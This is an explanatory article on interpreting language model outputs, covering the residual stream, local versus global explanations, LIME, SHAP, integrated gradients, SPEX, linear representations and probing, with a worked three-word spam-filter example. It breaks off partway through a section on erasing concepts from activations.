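# Explaining language model outputs from latent space: local and global interpretability and their limits

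## What are local explanations, global explanations and latent space?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists repeatedly, and uses the last of them to give a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate lists are points in the model's latent space, also called its activation space. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens there in terms people can understand.

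A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. A global explanation describes how the model maps inputs to outputs across the whole range of text it might receive. Researchers have many methods for local explanations and far fewer for global ones, and it is an open question whether an LLM will ever have a full global explanation.

### From text to the next token

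Most current LLMs are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict each token from the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector of *d* numbers from the embedding matrix, a learned table with one row for each vocabulary entry. Each layer of the network in turn revises the vector at every position in the text.

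Each transformer layer revises a vector by adding to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for a whole layer as new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output. The running vector is called the residual stream, and later work usually credits this view of transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream is the only channel through which one component can affect another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

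Attention moves information between positions, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head makes a "query" vector from the stream there. It also makes a "key" vector from the stream at each position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query (the larger their dot product), the more weight that key's position receives, and the weights sum to 1. The head then passes each position's vector through another pair of learned matrices, takes the weighted sum, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the fact that the subject is plural to the place where the verb has to come.

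The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the stream vector by its own input weights to get a single number, then passes that number through a simple non-linear function to get its activation. The layer then adds the neuron's output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. One can think of the input weights as a pattern and the output vector as what the neuron contributes when that pattern is present.

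After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because each component adds its output to the stream, the score of any token is a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding, if we treat the model's normalisation steps as fixed. This sum seems to partly explain the score, but it doesn't show why each component added what it did, which depends non-linearly on what all the earlier components added to the stream.

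Two sorts of number appear in this process. The parameters, or weights, are the entries of the embedding table, the attention matrices and the neurons' weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has up to 70 billion. The activations are the vectors and neuron values that the model computes along the way, and they change with every input. A prompt of *n* tokens that passes through *L* layers leaves *n* × *L* vectors of *d* numbers in the residual stream alone. Each of them is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and that is the sense in which "latent space" is a space. (Elsewhere in machine learning the term often means a compressed space where similar items sit close together. For a language model it covers the intermediate vectors whether or not they compress anything.)

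Reading the coordinates of these vectors one by one reveals little. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one could rotate all the vectors between two purely linear steps and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate there has to mean anything. Neurons are somewhat better candidates for individual interpretation because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

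### One output or the whole model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local from global explanations by what the person asking wants to know. A customer asking why a bank rejected a particular loan application wants a local explanation, while an astronomer asking which key features govern galaxy formation in general wants a global one. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call a model globally interpretable only if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, apply both terms to LLMs, but use "global" for a broad understanding of how the model works overall, which is a much less demanding standard. A claim to have explained a model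 globally may therefore refer to either standard.

An explanation is local if it may not hold for inputs slightly different from the one it explains. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. By contrast, the weights of a linear model describe the same relationship between inputs and output everywhere.

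Let *f* be the model and *x* one input. A local explanation is either a simple function *g* that gives nearly the same outputs as *f* for inputs close to *x*, or a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about *x* such that every input sharing those facts gets the same output. A global explanation is a simple function *g* that agrees with *f* over a whole distribution of inputs. The fidelity of *g* is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Guidotti and colleagues define both problems in a similar way. In the global problem, a method receives the black box and a dataset and must return a comprehensible predictor that imitates the box, along with a way to derive readable explanations from that predictor. In the local problem, the method also receives a single record and must return an explanation for that record only.

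These definitions were meant for classifiers. An LLM returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so "agrees" has to mean "gives a similar distribution". "Close to *x*" is also hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

### A filter with three words

Suppose a spam filter checks a message for three words, A, B and C, and records each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes *f* = (A and B) or C, and blocks the message if *f* = 1.

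The filter blocks a message with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. The reason "A and B are present" is sufficient, because the filter blocks every message that contains both words, with or without C. The filter allows a message with A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. Here the reason "A and C are absent" is sufficient, because the filter allows every message that lacks both words, with or without B. Both reasons are correct, and neither includes an unnecessary condition. Neither states the formula, which is the global explanation. The table lists all eight possible messages and the reason, if any, that applies to each.

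| A | B | C | Filter | Reason that covers the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | blocks | A and B are present |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | blocks | A and B are present |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | passes | A and C are absent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | A and C are absent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | passes | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | blocks | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | blocks | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | blocks | none |

Someone who knows both reasons can predict only half of the filter's behaviour. They would not know, for example, that C blocks a message by itself. How much B matters also depends on the message, since removing B reverses the outcome for the first message but changes nothing for the second.

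The other kind of local explanation, the simple function, behaves similarly. The rule *g* = (A and B) matches the filter on the first message and on all three messages that differ from it by one word, but on only five of the eight messages overall. Its fidelity as a global explanation depends on how often each message occurs, so a fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. If the eight messages are equally likely, the rule's fidelity is 62.5%. If C appears in only one message in a thousand, its fidelity is at least 99.9%, even though the rule still leaves out half of the formula.

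In this example, we can recover the formula by collecting local reasons. The reasons for the blocked messages are "A and B" and "C", and joining them with "or" gives *f*. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) mentions this kind of aggregation as a possible way to understand a model globally. But it gets harder as the number of possible messages grows. Thirty words, each present or absent, make more than a billion different messages, and one message can have several reasons (a message with all three words has two: "A and B", and "C"). *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a study of how hard such explanations are to compute, contrasts the exponential number of local sufficient explanations with the unique global one.

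Many explanations cover more than one message but not all of them. The 2021 survey counts reasons that hold for a group of nearby inputs as local, and notes that global methods for complex models often work only at the "modular level", explaining some parts of the model. For an LLM, the natural middle case is an explanation of how it does one task. An explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers would cover all 8,100 ordered pairs of them, but not how the model conjugates French verbs.

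An explanation can be local or global in two ways, in how many inputs it covers and in how much of the model it covers. The literature tends to conflate the two. For example, researchers classify probing differently, which means training a small classifier to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, list it among the local methods. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call it global because it describes the model over a whole distribution of data. Probing is global in the inputs it covers, but it doesn't explain the whole model, and Calderon and Reichart warn that a model may encode a property without using it for its predictions.

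### Faithful, plausible and readable by design

An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each of a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. The worst case the paper describes is a judge who receives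 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Their view seems right, so "faithful" needs a scope, just as "explanation" does.

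One way to avoid needing explanations after the fact is intrinsic interpretability, which means building a model that people can read in the first place, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The three-word filter is an example. Post hoc methods instead try to explain a trained model as it is. Lipton's strictest test of interpretability is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He stresses that size matters more than type here, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his categories, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. An LLM with billions of parameters fails the test by a wide margin, so attempts to explain its internal computation are mostly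 post hoc.

Calling an explanation "intrinsic" doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, though. Calderon and Reichart apply the word to the written justifications that a language model gives for its own answers, since the same system produces both, but they acknowledge that this system is an opaque network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs testing like any other. Researchers once considered attention weights inherently interpretable, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness.

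### What "higher-level logic" would mean

In a trivial sense, every LLM has a complete global description: its parameters. Anyone who has them can compute any output, but nobody can follow the computation. People who ask for the logic of a model want a set of variables and rules, far fewer than the parameters, that predicts what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two tests that fit this idea. In forward simulation, a person sees the explanation and an input and has to predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change to produce a different one. The filter's formula passes both tests for all eight messages.

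An explanation can predict every output of a model without describing how the model computes it. The formula (A or C) and (B or C) gives the same result as (A and B) or C on every message, so each has a fidelity of 100% to a filter that runs the other. But a filter that runs the first formula computes "A or C" and "B or C" as intermediate steps, while a filter that runs the second computes "A and B". Luo and colleagues observe that using fidelity to measure faithfulness assumes that models with the same behaviour reason in the same way, which is false for these two filters.

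Changing an intermediate value can distinguish the filters. If we give each filter an empty message and set one intermediate value to 1, the filter that computes "A and B" blocks the message, while the one that computes "A or C" still lets it pass because "B or C" is 0. A description of a model's higher-level logic therefore has to predict the effects of such changes as well as the ordinary outputs. In an LLM, the values to change are activations in latent space.

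## Why do most methods explain one output at a time?

The best-known explanation methods change one input, record how the output responds, and give each part of the input a score. They don't use the model's intermediate values. The most influential are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that people had historically called a model interpretable if they could summarise the whole model's behaviour succinctly, while newer methods summarised it only for a single prediction.

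### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single input. For text, it makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the complex model on every copy. It then fits a linear function that predicts the complex model's output from which words are present, using only a limited number of words and giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. LIME presents the function's coefficients as the explanation.

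The three-word filter, *f* = (A and B) or C, blocks a message that contains A and B but not C. Keeping or removing each of these two words gives four versions of the message, and the filter blocks only the complete one. If all four versions have equal weight, the best linear fit is ½A + ½B − ¼. If the weight halves with each word removed, the best fit is ⅔A + ⅔B − 4/9. Both fits rightly treat A and B as equally important, but the size of the coefficients depends on a weighting that the user chose. Even for the original message, the fits give ¾ and 8/9 instead of 1, because a sum of separate scores can't represent a rule that needs both words.

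A long text has too many possible altered copies to test, so LIME uses a random sample, and two runs may produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this variation because it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values and SHAP

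The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Suppose we start with an empty message and add its words one at a time, crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. The score of word *i* in a message of *n* words is

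φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

In the message with A and B only, whichever word arrives second triggers the block, so each scores 1/2. In a message with all three words there are six orders:

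| Order of arrival | Word that triggers the block |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

A and B therefore score 1/6 each, and C scores 2/3. These scores are correct, and they add up to 1, which is the difference between the filter's output for this message and for an empty one. But they don't determine the filter's rule. A filter that blocks a message only if it contains C together with A or B would give the same three scores on this message, but it differs from the first filter on two of the eight possible messages, the one containing only C and the one containing only A and B.

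Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which brought Shapley values and LIME into one framework. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a base value plus one score per feature. Only one way of setting the scores satisfies three conditions:

- The base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
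- A feature missing from the input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

The scores that meet these conditions are the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't produce them, but Lundberg and Lee derived weights that do. Their Kernel SHAP method is in effect LIME with those weights.

The user still has to decide what the "absence" of a word means. The scores above compare a message with an empty one, whereas SHAP's definition uses the model's expected output given the known words. If all eight messages are equally likely, the filter's base value is 5/8, and in the message with all three words, A and B score 1/12 each and C scores 5/24. C's score is now 2.5 times A's instead of 4 times, although neither the filter nor the message has changed. Both sets of scores are legitimate, but the first explains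 why the output differs from that of an empty message, and the second why it differs from the average output.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. A neural network's gradients are quick to compute, but they can mislead. To get gradients for the filter, we can let *a*, *b* and *c* take fractional values and write the filter as *f* = *ab* + *c* − *abc*. For the message with all three words, every gradient is zero, which suggests that no word mattered. The gradients are zero because the filter would still block the message if any one word were removed.

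Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

For text, the baseline can be an embedding vector of zeros, and for the filter it is the empty message. Along the path from the empty message to the one with all three words, the gradient for A is α − α², which integrates to 1/6, and the gradient for C is 1 − α², which integrates to 2/3. These are the Shapley values again, but only because of how we filled in the fractional inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the methods can differ, using a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the first number with the entire output, while the Shapley value splits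 the credit equally. They say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate them. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would separate a fault in the explanation from a fault in the model. (Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report.)

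One of the axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores. This is reasonable for assigning credit, but it means the scores can't distinguish a filter that computes "A and B" as an intermediate step from one with the same outputs that computes "A or C" instead. Integrated gradients uses the inside of the network to get its gradients, but its scores don't show which intermediate steps the network takes.

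### What changes with language models

These methods were mostly built for models that return one number, such as the probability that a review is positive. An LLM returns a text of many tokens, so researchers need to choose a single number to explain. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of keeping the original response fixed and measuring how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are masked. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of the response's probability given the whole prompt divided by its probability when that token is unknown. The second probability is an average over every token that could stand in that place, weighted by how likely each one is. Both approaches explain the exact wording of a response, so a sentence in the prompt could get a high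 score even if removing it would change only how the model words its answer.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for long prompts without some special structure, because three words have only eight subsets but 1,000 tokens have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Another problem is that masking produces strange texts. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that mixtures of the input and the baseline may look so unlike the training data that the scores partly reflect the model's response to unusual input.

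Many users can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface, so they can't get the gradients that integrated gradients requires. Shilpika and colleagues call their score model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but it needs the probabilities of individual tokens. They note that these are easy to get when the model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface, so a model-agnostic method may not work on every model a person can talk to.

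Language also depends heavily on combinations of words. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", though neither is positive by itself. This is the same problem as A and B in the filter, and it is common in ordinary prose.

### Searching for combinations

An explanation could include scores for pairs and larger groups of words, as the formula *ab* + *c* − *abc* does. But the groups that matter are hard to find, because a text of 1,000 words contains more than 8 trillion sets of five words. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for scoring combinations could handle only about 20 input features (words, sentences or other units), while SPEX (Spectral Explainer) can handle about 1,000.

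SPEX assumes that only a few combinations of words have much influence. It represents the model's output under masking as a sum of terms, one for each combination, where a term changes sign whenever one more of its words is masked. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. The algorithm chooses its masks so that each group of measurements adds many terms together, of which usually at most one is large. It then shifts the masks in a known pattern and records whether the large term changes sign. The sequence of sign changes identifies the words in the combination. Because the measurements are noisy, SPEX decodes the sequence with an error-correcting code from telecommunications.

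Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, using small models. They measured faithfulness as the share of variation in the model's output that the explanation predicted over 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature one score. In one 128-sentence example from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the most important combination of three sentences was exactly the three that human annotators had marked. This agreement is encouraging, but it is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotations don't quite match SPEX's output in form, because they are a flat set and SPEX returns combinations. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of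 datasets.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the words that contributed most to the error. SPEX found that both occurrences mattered in combination with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. That seems likely, but the result only shows which words mattered jointly, and another process inside the model could have produced the same pattern.

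SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain an input with 100 features, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many. The new method relies on the fact that when three words matter jointly, the pairs among them usually matter too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from a strong combination left another strong combination more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the combinations from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy on those two tasks. The explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those from a linear model with one score per feature. The largest language model in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, which is small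 by current standards.

Explanations that include combinations are richer, but they are still local. SPEX and ProxySPEX describe how a model responds to masked versions of one prompt. If a message to the filter contained all three words, a complete set of terms would give us the whole rule, because masking that message produces all eight possible messages. If it contained only A and B, we would get the term *ab* but learn nothing about C. Any prompt to an LLM is like the second message, because it leaves out almost everything the model could have been asked.

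### Are the usual reasons good ones?

Kancharla (2026) writes in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* that language researchers commonly emphasise local explanations because individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate. An example from Ribeiro and colleagues partly supports this. They describe a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but explaining a single prediction with LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden. The prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

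But readers judge such an explanation by comparing it with what they expected to see, which works well for catching a bad model but poorly for catching a bad explanation. Kancharla's own comparison has this weakness. Kancharla found integrated gradients more stable than SHAP on a small sentiment model, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, so a convincing but wrong explanation would pass.

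Another reason is that a simple function can fit a small region better than a large one. This is the strongest argument for local methods, and it held for the rule "A and B", which fitted the filter better near one message than overall. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful locally, but that finding one people can understand remains a challenge for complex models. They concede, though, that even a local linear explanation may fail if the model is highly non-linear close to the input. When Butler and colleagues added more masks, the faithfulness of their linear baseline levelled off, while that of ProxySPEX kept improving. They also cite earlier results in which SHAP scores predicted masked outputs less accurately than always predicting the average would have. That isn't quite a fair test of SHAP, which isn't designed to predict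 outputs under random masking, and removing half of a prompt is hardly a small change, but it does show that a local explanation of an LLM can be inaccurate.

Demand also favours local explanations. Calderon and Reichart point out that customers and physicians care about individual decisions, while scientists and business decision-makers generally want broader patterns explained. Their count of published papers fits this, with local explanations used in 66.5% of healthcare papers and 25% of neuroscience papers.

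European law also focuses mostly on individual decisions. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far changes in the personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

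So the Court didn't accept a complete global description as an explanation, at least not one the customer couldn't follow. But it didn't endorse feature scores either, and they may not satisfy its test. In the message with all three words, C has by far the highest Shapley value, yet the filter would still block the message if the sender removed only C. The sender would also have to remove A or B to get it through. The words "actually applied" also seem to require that the explanation be faithful as well as intelligible.

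Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a similar right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

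The last common reason is access. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, say that global and mechanistic methods generally need a model's weights and don't work on models available only through a text interface. LIME and SHAP need only inputs and outputs. Yet Calderon and Reichart classify just 15.4% of the papers in natural language processing (NLP) as model-agnostic, so most researchers in the field evidently use model-specific methods. That figure probably understates how many methods work without the weights, because it counts a model's written explanations of its own answers as model-specific, even though getting them takes only a text interface. Researchers can also study a closed model globally by running a large set of test questions through it and describing its behaviour across all of them.

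Convenience probably matters too. Calderon and Reichart think many researchers outside NLP choose LIME and SHAP because the software is familiar and well documented, and they consider this a bad reason.

### Does local explanation really dominate?

Researchers surveying the field often say that most methods explain one output at a time, without giving a figure. For example, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, call these local explanations the most common method for deep neural networks, and Singh and colleagues call them "a major focus" of recent work.

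Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers and used an LLM to select the 2,009 relevant ones, which ran to mid-2024, and label each one. In NLP, 57.3% of the papers were local and 42.7% were global. In fields outside computer science, 61.7% were local and 38.3% were global. One of the two researchers checked a random sample of 100 papers by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct for each property. Local explanation is therefore more common, but by a smaller margin than the surveys imply.

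The share of papers that count as global depends heavily on how "global" is defined. Calderon and Reichart count probing and mechanistic interpretability as global, as do Singh and colleagues. Shilpika and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as a third level, next to local and global. Like a probe, a mechanistic study can cover many inputs without explaining the whole model, for example by describing how a few attention heads carry out one task. In Calderon and Reichart's data, probing and mechanistic interpretability each make up about 12% of NLP papers. If all of those papers were labeled global, removing them would reduce the global share from 42.7% to roughly 19%. Some of the remainder would be test sets that describe what a model does without explaining why.

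The count is also more than two years old, and it isn't clear whether the balance has since moved toward local or global methods. Among NLP papers from 2023 and 2024, 30.8% of those that used LLMs studied written explanations, which are local, compared with 10.9% of those that didn't. Mechanistic work was also more common in the LLM papers, at 15.2% against 10.6%. A count of papers is weak evidence of how often people use each kind of explanation, since anyone who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer is asking for a local one.

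To compare the literature fairly, we would record how many inputs each paper's explanation covers and how much of the model. We would probably find many papers that explain single outputs, and many that explain one property, component or task over a large number of inputs. We would find very few, if any, that explain an entire LLM over its whole range of inputs. The usual claim that local explanation dominates is therefore only modestly true of the literature, but whole-model explanations are rare however we classify the other papers.

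## How is information read out of a latent space?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record the intermediate values that LIME, SHAP and SPEX do not examine, but these values are unlabeled. Most methods for reading them assume that concepts correspond to directions in latent space.

### Concepts as directions

This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that the concept's strength for a given input is the projection of the activation onto that direction. If *h* is the activation and *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the projection is the dot product *h* · *u*.

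Suppose a latent space has two dimensions and the direction for "this text is in French" is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so French is strongly present. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0, although its numbers are just as large. Adding 2*u* to it gives (5.2, −1.4), which has a projection of 2. The hypothesis predicts that the model will then behave as if the text were somewhat French.

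Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "linear": that the difference between "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman", that a linear classifier can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. They proved that these meanings are connected at a model's last layer, and tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words to get a direction, then checked whether a pair they had left out pointed the same way. The left-out pairs matched the direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. When they added more and more of a male-to-female vector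 to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" fell out of the top five.

Training doesn't determine the angles between concepts' directions, though. A model scores each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. If we double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the first coordinate of every word vector, all the scores stay the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues chose a measure of angle that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as language and gender, and found that most pairs in LLaMA-2 roughly fitted it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) records this objection.

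Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false because some features take more than one dimension. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset for every claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

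Whether a classifier can read information from a model's activations can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of Othello games and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. They first trained linear classifiers to tell black discs from white ones, which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Linear classifiers trained to tell "my" discs from "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

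It isn't clear why linear directions appear in some cases and not others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that they arise in a simplified model of next-token prediction. How often a relation appears in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which two language models represented the link between countries and capitals linearly, but not the link between companies and their chief executives, which appears less often in text. They also note that the theory mostly covers the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

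### Probes

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the vector for each word at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The model's own weights don't change. A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the word's vector and the matrix *A* has a row for each label, so each row acts as a direction in the latent space. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that weren't used to train it.

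High accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the vector for "walk" and memorises that "walk" is a verb. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

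Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer, were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large non-linear probe does almost as well on random ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because it can identify the word more easily there.

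*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, because "love" would always be a noun or always a verb and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially on a random baseline model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects. Reporting selectivity still seems much better than reporting accuracy alone.

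A selective probe may also detect something that the model never computes. For example, the inputs of the three-word filter, (A and B) or C, can be treated as an activation. The linear rule A + B > 1.5 then detects "A and B" without error. This works even for the version of the filter whose intermediate steps are "A or C" and "B or C", because the probe itself combines A and B.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene on the activation. They can erase the concept by subtracting the activation's projection onto the probe's direction:

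*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

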